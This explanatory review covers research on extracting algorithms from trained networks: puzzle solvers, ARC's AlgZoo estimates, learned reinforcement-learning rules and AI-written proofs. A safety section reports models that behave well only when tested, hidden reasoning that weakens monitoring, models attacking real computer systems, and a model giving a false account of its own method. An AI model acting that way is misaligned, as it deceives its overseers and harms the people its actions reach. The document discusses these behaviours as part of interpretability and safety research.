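*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, November 2026) showed that a solver for these puzzles needs to learn little. Its solver, CRAM, gives every filled-in board an energy, the sum of learned costs for single cells and pairs of cells. To solve a Sudoku, CRAM keeps the clues fixed, fills the other cells at random, and then repeatedly draws a new digit for one of them, favouring digits with a low cost. The randomness helps it escape local minima. It stops when the energy is as low as that of the solved training puzzles.

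| Solver | Parameters, Sudoku | Sudokus solved (%) | Parameters, mazes | Mazes solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 54.6 | 27 million | 40.0 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 5 million | 85.7 | 6.8 million | 92.2 |
| CRAM, learned | 7,700 | 99.996 | 18 | 100 |
| CRAM, set by hand | 1 | 100 | 3 | 100 |

CRAM's learned costs are readable. In Sudoku, they penalise equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, which CRAM learned without being given those groupings. In mazes with a single correct path, searching with its 18 costs carries out dead-end filling, the known algorithm that recurrent maze solvers approximate, but only if the search begins with every open square marked as part of the path. A maze with no squares marked has a lower energy than the solution, so the costs alone do not determine the algorithm.

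*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) finds the same Sudoku rules by counting. In 1,000 solved puzzles, its network finds 7,290 forbidden combinations (9 digits for each of the 810 pairs of cells) and 243 facts that always hold (one for each digit in each row, column and box). The network attaches a multiplier to each rule, and it solves no puzzles if these multipliers can't build up over time.

CRAM's success shows that Sudoku itself isn't the reason researchers have found no compact description of the HRM, but it doesn't show that the HRM uses the same procedure. CRAM is also easier to interpret by design, because its form was fixed in advance and training only supplied the costs.

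However, a model with an explicit energy may still lack a readable rule. The models in *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) also solve puzzles by lowering an energy, but a transformer block computes that energy, and the smallest model has 1.8 million parameters. Hoover and colleagues' retrained versions solved 99.85 per cent of the Sudokus. Their steps are a form of gradient descent, but the energy they lower is a learned function with no short description. The energy is a sum of one term per square, so it can still be partly interpreted. In mazes with more than one route, an early design assigned path squares negative energy, so a long detour could have lower energy than a short path. Preventing negative terms fixed this.

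Hoover and colleagues warn against reading much into high scores on these puzzles, since a few rules about pairs of cells are enough to solve them. Finding the shortest of several routes through a maze is harder for CRAM, because it must first work out each square's distance from the goal. A version with additional hidden variables solved nearly all such mazes, but the researchers had to design it with that task in mind.

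## How can one tell whether a recovered algorithm is right and complete?

A recovered algorithm can pass every test and still be wrong, because a different algorithm may pass the same tests. It can also be correct but leave out part of what the network does. One demanding standard for completeness requires an explanation to let people calculate the network's accuracy without running it on examples. Researchers have met this standard for a trained network with 10 weights and roughly met it for one with 32, but not for one with 432.

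### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks so small that they could search for every possible explanation. The main task was "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first or only the second is 1. The researchers counted 56 formulas for "exclusive or" that were short enough for a network of this depth.

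Their example network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that performed the task perfectly with the rest removed. They then read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all. One neuron can have several readings. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs outputs 0, 1 or 2. It computes "both inputs are 1" if only 2 counts as "on", but "at least one input is 1" if 1 also counts.

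Starting with a candidate algorithm and searching for it in the network did not show which algorithm the network used. Méloux and colleagues took two formulas and looked for neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate results when values were swapped in from other inputs. Both formulas passed every swap test, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from formulas. The final layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 valid circuits.

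The problem is probably less severe for richer tasks than these counts suggest. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to expose a wrong explanation. Networks that had to compute several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations. Still, Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

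Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, several explanations of a network may serve equally well if people only want to predict or control it. Rival explanations become a problem when they agree on the tested inputs but disagree on others. Choosing the simplest one is unreliable, because two very different explanations may differ in size by a single neuron. Méloux and colleagues prefer to require evidence that whatever an explanation leaves out has no effect.

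### Translations that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction, the usual formal test of whether a network matches an algorithm, translates the network's hidden states into the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this translation can be arbitrarily complex, a network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer, that for any given output each layer has a state that produces it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

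Under these assumptions, a complicated enough translation can recover the input from the hidden state and compute what the algorithm would have computed by that point. After a swap, it can produce a hidden state that makes the remaining layers output the algorithm's answer. We then learn almost nothing about the network from a perfect score, because the translation is carrying out the algorithm itself.

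Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice, using language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The models were given sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. With a flexible translation, models with random weights matched this algorithm on 100 per cent of swaps, although they could not do the task. A flexible translation also fitted the largest model almost perfectly throughout training, even though that model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

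One reply is to allow only simple translations. When Sutter and colleagues used linear ones, the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task, as one would expect if the match reflected something the model had learned. But even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model, so the translations may have learned part of the task themselves. Some networks also store information in non-linear form, which a linear translation would miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

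A better reply is to require that the translation also work on new kinds of input. The flexible translations worked on new sentences, but they failed when those sentences contained names that were not in the translation's training data. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect translation exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting.

Untrained networks make a useful control for other methods too. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The paper's title, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, refers to a similar error in neuroscience, where researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical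 estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

By these standards, some recovered algorithms are well supported. The formulas for EAGLE have three constants per layer and reproduce the transformer's states directly, with no flexible translation. Researchers used the account of the Sokoban planner to find a change in the weights that let the network solve a much larger level. The claim that NeuroSAT works like a semidefinite relaxation has not passed a comparable test.

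### Explanations as estimates of performance

A correct description of some neurons may still leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, proposes a way to measure how much is missing. It treats an explanation of a trained network as a "mechanistic estimate", which deduces the network's accuracy from its weights, whereas sampling runs the network on many examples and counts the right answers.

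Before any analysis, one might estimate that a network choosing among ten options is right 10 per cent of the time, which counts as a very crude mechanistic estimate. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, concedes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of the network, so a correlation between two neurons observed on 100 inputs doesn't count until someone has derived it from the weights.

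The Center judges estimates in two ways. The simpler one compares their error with the error of sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If a network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, running it on 10,000 random inputs gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. For the 432-weight network described below, that takes about 29 million multiplications. A mechanistic estimate must be at least as accurate with no more computation, on average over many similar networks, since a single estimate could be right by luck.

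The other method, surprise accounting, measures coincidences in bits. If an explanation depends on a fact that had a one-in-two chance of being true, such as a weight being positive, that adds one bit of surprise. A fact with a one-in-2,048 chance adds 11 bits. Any accuracy the explanation doesn't account for adds to the total. Training selects weights that work from a vast number that don't, and this selection can also be measured in bits. If the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection, the Center considers the network fully understood, because training accounts for all the coincidences.

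### Networks that find the second-largest number

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The Center's researchers have spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list one number at a time and output the position of the second largest.

| Weights | Neurons | Length of list | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy of a hand-built network (%) | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
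| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99 | 100 | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5 | 99.99 | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3 | 99 | No |

For a list of two, the second largest is simply the smaller number. Write R for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and p and q for the two neurons, which start at 0. In the hand-built version, each number x updates them by

new p = R(x − p + q)

new q = R(p − q − x)

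The final score is p − q for the first position and q − p for the second. After the first number, p − q equals that number, whether it is positive or negative. After the second, it equals the second number minus the first. If the numbers are 3 and then 5, (p, q) becomes (3, 0) and then (2, 0), so the scores are 2 and −2 and the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network has weights with the same signs but less tidy values. For any fixed set of active neurons, the network is linear, so its behaviour divides into six regions. In each, the difference between the scores is a multiple of the first number minus a multiple of the second. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct multiple is larger. In the other two, the multiples have to be almost equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. This mismatch leaves a thin wedge of inputs that the network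 gets wrong, covering one part in 2π × 2,048 of all directions. That predicts one error in about 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

| What the explanation has to check | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|
| The signs of 10 weights, and whether 4 of them are larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which multiple is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
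| That the multiples nearly agree in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The Alignment Research Center considers this a full explanation because training probably had to make the multiples nearly equal, which plausibly took about 40 bits of selection. That argument rests on judgement rather than measurement, so the estimate of the error rate is much firmer evidence that the explanation is complete.

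Checking every region doesn't scale, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For the network with 32 weights, the researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid repeating similar checks. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, but are less sure that their explanation is complete.

### A running maximum in two neurons

The network with 432 weights has far too many regions to check, so the researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable job. After rescaling, they found two that receive almost nothing from the other 14. If A and B stand for these neurons and x for the latest number, their weights are approximately

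new A = R(A + B)

new B = R(x − A − B)

The sum of the two neurons, A + B, is always the largest number so far, counting the starting value of 0. Suppose the sum is M before the next input x. M is never negative, so the new A is M. The new B is R(x − M), which is x − M if x is larger than M and 0 otherwise. The new sum is therefore the larger of x and M, which is the new maximum. Since A + B starts at 0, the same holds after every step.

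| Number read | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

A holds the maximum one step late, and B holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. Because they are stored separately, another neuron can compute R(A − x) from the old value of A, which doesn't yet include the previous number. When the network reads 0.3, this neuron gets 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Adding back the 0.3 gives 0.5, the maximum of the list without the 1.2. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest number. Another neuron leaves out the number two steps back.

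The researchers extended the idea to a hand-built network that computes all ten of these "leave-one-out" maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time. But it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network must do at least part of the job differently. The analysis covers only five of the trained network's neurons. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and the researchers haven't worked out how errors in their approximations accumulate. The hand-built network also makes far fewer mistakes than the trained one, so it can't explain why the trained network fails on 4.7 per cent of lists.

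The Alignment Research Center issued a public challenge to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. It would regard success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks as a major breakthrough. Online replies made some progress. One reader found that four neurons closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest occurred.

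Martin Keane set every number except the two largest to zero. Once he knew which neurons were active at each step, he could combine the remaining steps into a single matrix for each pair of positions by multiplying them together. The dynamics were quite different depending on whether the largest or second-largest number came first. But the network makes no mistakes when the other eight numbers are zero, so this simplification removes the errors that an estimate would have to count. Both replies also rely on observed activations, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to derive the activation patterns from the weights.

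In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest of a few numbers, then used computer-assisted proofs to set lower limits on the transformers' accuracy. Running a transformer on every possible input also proves its accuracy, but that proof is long and doesn't explain how the model works. Shorter proofs had to use the structure of the weights, and more faithful explanations led to tighter limits. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulated. A proof has to allow for all these errors adding up in the same direction. A mechanistic estimate can treat unrelated errors as partly cancelling, so it is easier to obtain than a proof but gives no guarantee.

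The Center has since put much of its effort into random networks. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, offer at least $100,000 in prizes for better ways to calculate the average output of such networks from their weights. The contest began with networks that have eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. According to Winer, the Center already has an algorithm that beats sampling on networks of this type. Random networks are untrained, though, so they contain no learned procedure to recover. Extending the approach to trained networks would require detecting the structure that training adds and passing it to the estimator.

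### A known function that was hard to recognise

AlgZoo's networks perform a simple task in a way that nobody fully understands. The trading firm Jane Street, by contrast, set a puzzle by hiding a well-known function in a network it built by hand. *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a student named Alex solved it. The network took in text and output 0 for almost every input. Solvers had all the weights, which were whole numbers.

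Alex soon understood the last two layers. They compared 16 numbers from the earlier layers with 16 fixed ones, and output 1 only if all of them matched. To test whether whole numbers v and x are equal, they used

R(v − x − 1) − 2R(v − x) + R(v − x + 1)

which is 1 if v = x and 0 otherwise. The rest of the network had about 2,500 layers of weights. Alex merged neurons that only passed a value on, which cut the problem from roughly 2 million nodes to 75,000, and then tried automatic solvers, including a SAT solver. They simplified the network further but never found an input that produced a 1.

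He made progress by thinking about who had built the network. A puzzle that can be solved, but not by brute force, probably contains a function that is hard to reverse. The layer widths also repeated a pattern 32 times, and according to ChatGPT, common hash functions, which scramble a text into a fixed-length number, often work in 32 blocks. He ran several on the same text, and one, MD5, gave exactly the numbers that reached the last two layers. Someone who had never heard of MD5 could have traced every connection and thought the method was new.

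Even then, "the network computes MD5" was not completely true, because the output was wrong for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex matched the network's neurons to the variables of MD5 and traced the fault to the first seven layers, which stored the length of the text incorrectly. A length of 384 bits should have been stored as 128, 1, 0, 0 (128 + 1 × 256), but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. When he reported this, Jane Street told him that the bug was unintentional. Even the network's designers had an incomplete description of it, and tests on short texts would never have revealed the bug.

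### How much completeness does safety need?

The reason to want a complete account is that testing can miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in ten million, a test on a million random inputs has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple safety scheme in which one system detects catastrophic outputs, a search looks for inputs that cause them, and training makes them less likely. The scheme depends on finding such inputs. Winer hopes that a good enough mechanistic estimator could calculate the probability of catastrophe without any examples, and that developers could then train the model to lower it. This would help most with a model that behaves well whenever it might be under test. The aim is a reliable estimate of that probability, which doesn't require anyone to understand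 the model.

The Alignment Research Center argues that explaining AlgZoo's networks is practically a prerequisite for fully explaining language models, because language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks. It also thinks researchers have worked too little on fully explaining slightly complex networks, compared with partially explaining enormously complex ones.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), is more optimistic about large models. He believes that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network made sense, which helped convince many researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons largely to flaws in that network's architecture. With ordinary improvements and the same training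 data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

However, one can understand a network's neurons without having a complete account of the network. The running maximum in AlgZoo is perfectly clear, but the network's accuracy remains unexplained. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a related result from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. That average is impressive, but a behaviour that appears once in ten million inputs could depend entirely on the removed activations.

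The largest AI companies have moved towards partial tools. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

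Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their output. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Models have also misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems, and investigators want to know what the model was representing internally when it acted. A tool can help them find out without explaining the whole network. Lindsey also thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activations.

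The change of priorities is good evidence that full understanding is too far off to help with current models. It is weaker evidence against the argument for completeness, because investigations start from misbehaviour someone has noticed and monitors have to be tested on known examples, so neither gives the probability of a failure nobody has seen. A complete estimate would give that probability, but with the methods available in January 2026, the Alignment Research Center could not produce a competitive one for a network of 16 neurons.

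## Have learned procedures given people new algorithms?

A few learned procedures have given people new algorithms, mostly for optimisation and machine learning. In the best-documented case, researchers plotted a function that a network had learned and wrote down a formula with the same main features. But language models wrote out the most striking new algorithms of 2026 as text, with proofs, so nobody had to interpret the models' weights.

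### Four tests

To count as new and usable, a recovered algorithm has to pass four tests. People must be able to state it without the network, since otherwise they can only copy the weights. It must not already be in the literature, and it must work outside the range of the training examples. It must also beat existing methods in some setting or add something to them. The table applies these tests to five methods from earlier sections.

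| Method | Stated without the network? | New? | Works outside the training range? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALISTA | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the signal is sparse enough | Yes, faster than ISTA |
| Chebyshev steps | Yes | No, but some of the uses were | Yes, for any known range of curvatures | Yes, faster than a constant step size |
| EAGLE | Yes | Partly, since GD++ is nearly the same rule | Yes, with a proof | When communication between machines is the bottleneck |
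| Spectral Line Navigation | Yes | A variant of a known idea | Unknown for larger graphs | No, breadth-first search is exact |
| Pizza | Yes | Probably | The formula extends to other moduli | No, ordinary addition is simpler |

Pizza and Spectral Line Navigation could hardly have passed the last test, because addition and shortest paths already have fast, exact methods. Researchers often study such tasks because the right answers are easy to check, and this choice partly explains the shortage of useful discoveries. Reinforcement learning is a more promising place to look, because nobody knows the best method.

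### A learned function turned into a formula

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards. Its policy is the probability it gives to each action in each situation. After a batch of trials, the training program estimates each action's advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The estimates are noisy, so a large change to the policy can make it much worse.

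The standard way to limit the change is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, so that r = 1 means no change. PPO adjusts the policy to increase the average of

r · A − f(r, A)

where f is a penalty, called the drift function. PPO's penalty cancels any further gain once r has moved more than a fixed amount, such as 0.2, in the direction that A favours.

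*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) replaced this penalty with a small neural network, designed so that its output is never negative and has zero value and zero slope at r = 1. An earlier theorem guarantees that with any such penalty, no update makes the policy worse, and the policy approaches the best possible one. The guarantee assumes that every update finds the exact maximum, which practical training only approximates.

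To train the penalty network, Lu and colleagues made slightly altered copies of it, trained an agent from scratch with each copy, and moved the weights towards the copies whose agents received the most reward. They did this for 672 rounds of 32 copies, or about 21,500 agents, each learning to control a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The network began as PPO's penalty plus a small correction. If PPO had been optimal, training could have reduced the correction to zero, but it did not.

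The learned penalty depends on only two numbers, r and A, so Lu and colleagues could plot it completely. They plotted the slope of r · A − f as r changes, which shows how strongly training pushes an action's probability up or down. Two features stood out, and they wrote a formula that reproduces both:

f = R( (r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A / 2) )  if A is zero or positive

f = R( A ln r − 0.6 tanh(A ln r / 0.6) )  if A is negative

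R replaces negative numbers with zero, as before. The function tanh stays close to its input near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so the penalty is tiny for small changes and grows for large ones. The table shows the push each penalty produces, with PPO's limit set at 0.2.

| Advantage A | Ratio r | Push with PPO | Push with the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.42 |
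| 4 | 1.1 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

Lu and colleagues call the first feature cautious optimism. When an action looks good, the formula keeps raising its probability beyond PPO's limit, but with a weaker and weaker push. The push fades sooner for very large advantages, which may reflect estimation errors. At r = 3, an action with an advantage of 4 gets a weaker push than one with an advantage of 1.

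The second feature, rollback, limits how far the formula lowers the probability of actions that look bad. With an advantage of −1, the formula lowers the action's probability to about 56 per cent of its old value, and pushes it back up if it falls further. The agent therefore keeps trying actions that did badly at first. Both features spread the policy's probability over more actions, which helps the agent explore. Researchers often add a separate reward term for this purpose, but the learned penalty had the same effect without one.

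Lu and colleagues named the resulting algorithm Discovered Policy Optimisation. On a range of simulated robots, with ten training runs on each, it matched the learned network and did better than PPO on most of them, although the network had trained only on Ant. They used settings that others had chosen for PPO, which if anything favoured PPO. The formula does not fully describe the learned function, because they left out a set of sharp spikes near r = 1 after finding that adding them did not improve performance.

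It clearly passes the first test, and the results on other robots are good evidence that it passes the third and fourth. Its novelty is less clear, because other researchers had already proposed a form of rollback for PPO. The new part is the combination and the exact formula. Lu and colleagues also warn that the learned function may have adapted to details of the PPO implementation they built on.

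The discovery depended heavily on the human algorithm it started from. When Lu and colleagues trained a penalty network from scratch, it learned to limit policy changes much as PPO does, but only for negative advantages. The agents trained with it did much worse. Lu and colleagues suspect the network needed far more training.

### A better rule that has no formula

Lu and colleagues used few inputs partly because more would have made the function harder to analyse. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) builds on their method and lets the learned rule change as an agent's training progresses. DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, keeps much less of the human design.

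Its forerunner was a system described in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020). They asked whether a program could find alternatives to basic concepts in reinforcement learning, such as the value function, which predicts the total reward an agent can expect from its present situation. Nearly every hand-made method relies on such a prediction. According to Lu and colleagues, the 2020 system learned simple tasks efficiently without these concepts built in but did not outperform hand-made algorithms.

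In DiscoRL, a meta-network supplies the update rule for many agents that learn to play Atari video games. Training uses the agents' results to improve the meta-network. Each agent learns a policy and a set of predictions. The designers specified what only some of these predictions represent, and training the meta-network determines what the others represent.

Disco57, a rule learned from 57 Atari games, scored 13.86 on those games, according to the *Paper Notes* on *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. Hand-made rules scored lower. Disco57 also worked on three sets of games that played no part in its training, including the dungeon game NetHack, which suggests that it had not simply adapted to Atari. Training on a more varied collection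 of environments produced a second rule, Disco103, which did better still.

The researchers then examined what the predictions represent. On Google DeepMind's *disco rl* page, they report that the predictions carry information about events some way ahead, such as large rewards and how evenly the agent will spread its probability among actions. They call this meaning novel because it matches no standard quantity. But this finding, like a probe's accuracy, reveals little about how the rule combines the predictions to change the policy.

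Nobody has published a formula for the whole DiscoRL rule, so people who want to use it have to run the network. DiscoRL passes the last two tests and fails the first. This may not matter much to someone who only wants better agents, but it matters more to someone who wants to prove that the rule is safe to use in a new setting or to borrow one of its ideas for a different algorithm.

### A recipe for self-modifying networks

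A learned rule such as DiscoRL's changes the weights of another network, but a learned procedure can also change weights in its own network. *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) studies networks that do this and sets out a general way to extract algorithms from them.

An AutoHebb network has fixed weights, which come from training, and plastic weights P, which start at zero and change while the network is in use. After each answer, the plastic weights follow

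new P = λP + η m · (output activity)(input activity)ᵀ

where λ and η are constants. A connection changes most when the neurons at both of its ends are strongly active, an idea from neuroscience called Hebbian learning. The number m comes from a small control network, which receives the main network's activity and whether the answer was right. It determines how much the weights change and in which direction.

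One of the tasks is to learn a hidden ranking. The network receives pairs of neighbouring items, such as A and B or B and C, and has to pick the higher one. It then has to do the same for new pairs, such as B and D. Training used rankings of eight items, with each item represented by a random list of 100 numbers that are 1 or −1. On the new pairs, excluding those with the top or bottom item, networks with one control signal were right 90.4 per cent of the time and networks with two 98.6 per cent. The best of the other learning systems in the comparison reached 87.8 per cent.

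The extraction has four steps:

1. Retrain the network with fewer and fewer components to find the simplest version that still does the task.
2. Record its fixed weights, its activity and its control signal under different conditions.
3. Replace irregular parts with idealised ones, and check by reasoning or retraining that the network still works.
4. Write out the combined effect of all the weight changes as a formula and simplify it.

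The simplest network for the ranking task had no hidden layer. Its fixed weights were roughly opposite for the two positions, so it gave each item a score and subtracted the second score from the first. In the idealised version, the control signal is zero after a right answer, but after a wrong one it changes both scores by an amount proportional to their difference.

Suppose A should rank above B and B above C, but their scores start at 2, 6 and 4. If η is 1 divided by the length of an item's list, and the lists don't overlap (their products sum to zero), an error on a pair of items swaps their scores.

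| Pair shown | Answer | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| A and B | Wrong | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B and C | Wrong | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The network also gets A and C right, although the two have never appeared together. It keeps separate scores for an item in the first and second position, so the same exchanges have to happen with the pairs in reverse order. In this idealised case, the procedure is essentially bubble sort. Random lists overlap a little, so in practice each correction also slightly disturbs the other scores.

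Levine and colleagues prove that with this value of η, and a tiny random change to the starting weights, the idealised network eventually learns every pair it keeps seeing, provided some set of weights can get them all right. With lists of 100 numbers, such weights almost certainly exist for up to about 90 items. The proof therefore covers many more items than the eight used in training, and does so more convincingly than tests on a trained network could.

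The result is neither new nor useful as a sorting method, since an ordinary program could work out the ranking from the same answers. Levine and colleagues see its value partly in neuroscience, where an explicit algorithm would let researchers make predictions about how animals learn rankings. They also analysed a harder task, where the network must join two rankings after seeing a single pair that links them. The simplest network that succeeded at this task needed two sets of plastic weights, one to retrieve the items that had appeared alongside the current ones and one to store past responses.

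Simplifying the network in the recipe's first step can replace the procedure one wanted to understand with a different one. Levine and colleagues left the most accurate networks, those with two control signals, out of their algorithmic analysis, so the recovered algorithm may not explain why these networks do better. They also acknowledge that the original control signal may produce behaviour that their idealised version lacks.

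### Algorithms delivered as code or proof

Interpretation is unnecessary if the network's output is itself an algorithm. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a network trained to play a single-player game, searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. For 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, it found a method with 47 multiplications, where the standard fast method needs 49. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to choose among them, found a method with 48 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers. Anyone could check either result by multiplying out the algebra, without knowing how the system had found it.

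By October 2026, models were producing algorithms together with general proofs. In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) lists some of the results in a collection of 722 manuscripts from OpenAI. One is a method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The clearest example here is 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem in which every clause has up to three alternatives. Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. In August 2026, the website entry *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* still listed about 1.307ⁿ, or roughly 2^(0.39n), as the best known running time. Under the exponential time hypothesis, such improvements have a limit, because every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

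Two companies' models refuted it independently. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it is

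2 to the power O( n · log log n / √(log n) )

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c.

Other people could work with the result almost at once. By the time Fortnow wrote, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, and Bernardo Subercaseaux had pointed out a consequence for simulating another type of computation. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own but ChatGPT had been "invaluable" for exploring definitions and proofs. By contrast, researchers needed eight years to prove how LISTA's trained matrices relate to the problem it solves.

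The new algorithm easily passes the first three tests, but whether it passes the fourth depends on whether one wants it for theory or for practical use. In theory, it removes the support for many results showing that other problems are hard, though Fortnow notes that those problems may still be hard. In practice, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, which is more than any computer could store. With 100 variables, trying every assignment means 2^100 attempts, while the previous record corresponds to about 2^39 steps. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the backtracking solvers in practical use.

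When a computer has checked a proof, people only need to check that the statement in Lean is the intended one. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, raises this concern about OpenAI's collection of manuscripts. Szeider read the Lean statement for the 3-SAT algorithm and found it correct, though its bound is slightly weaker than the paper's. Checking one statement is far less work than checking that a recovered algorithm matches a network.

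### What reading weights can still offer

Asking a capable model to write a new algorithm is now a much better way to get one than trying to extract it from a trained network. Fortnow reports that OpenAI's model solved less than 10 per cent of the problems it was given, but nobody has recovered anything of comparable importance from a network's weights.

The algorithm a model writes down is different from the procedure it runs to find that algorithm. The 3-SAT paper describes a method for solving 3-SAT but not how Claude found it. The procedure Claude used to find it is arguably more valuable, since it might also explain which other problems the model can solve. Researchers would have to examine the model's hidden states and weights to learn this procedure, because a model's own account is unreliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a false account of how it does addition.

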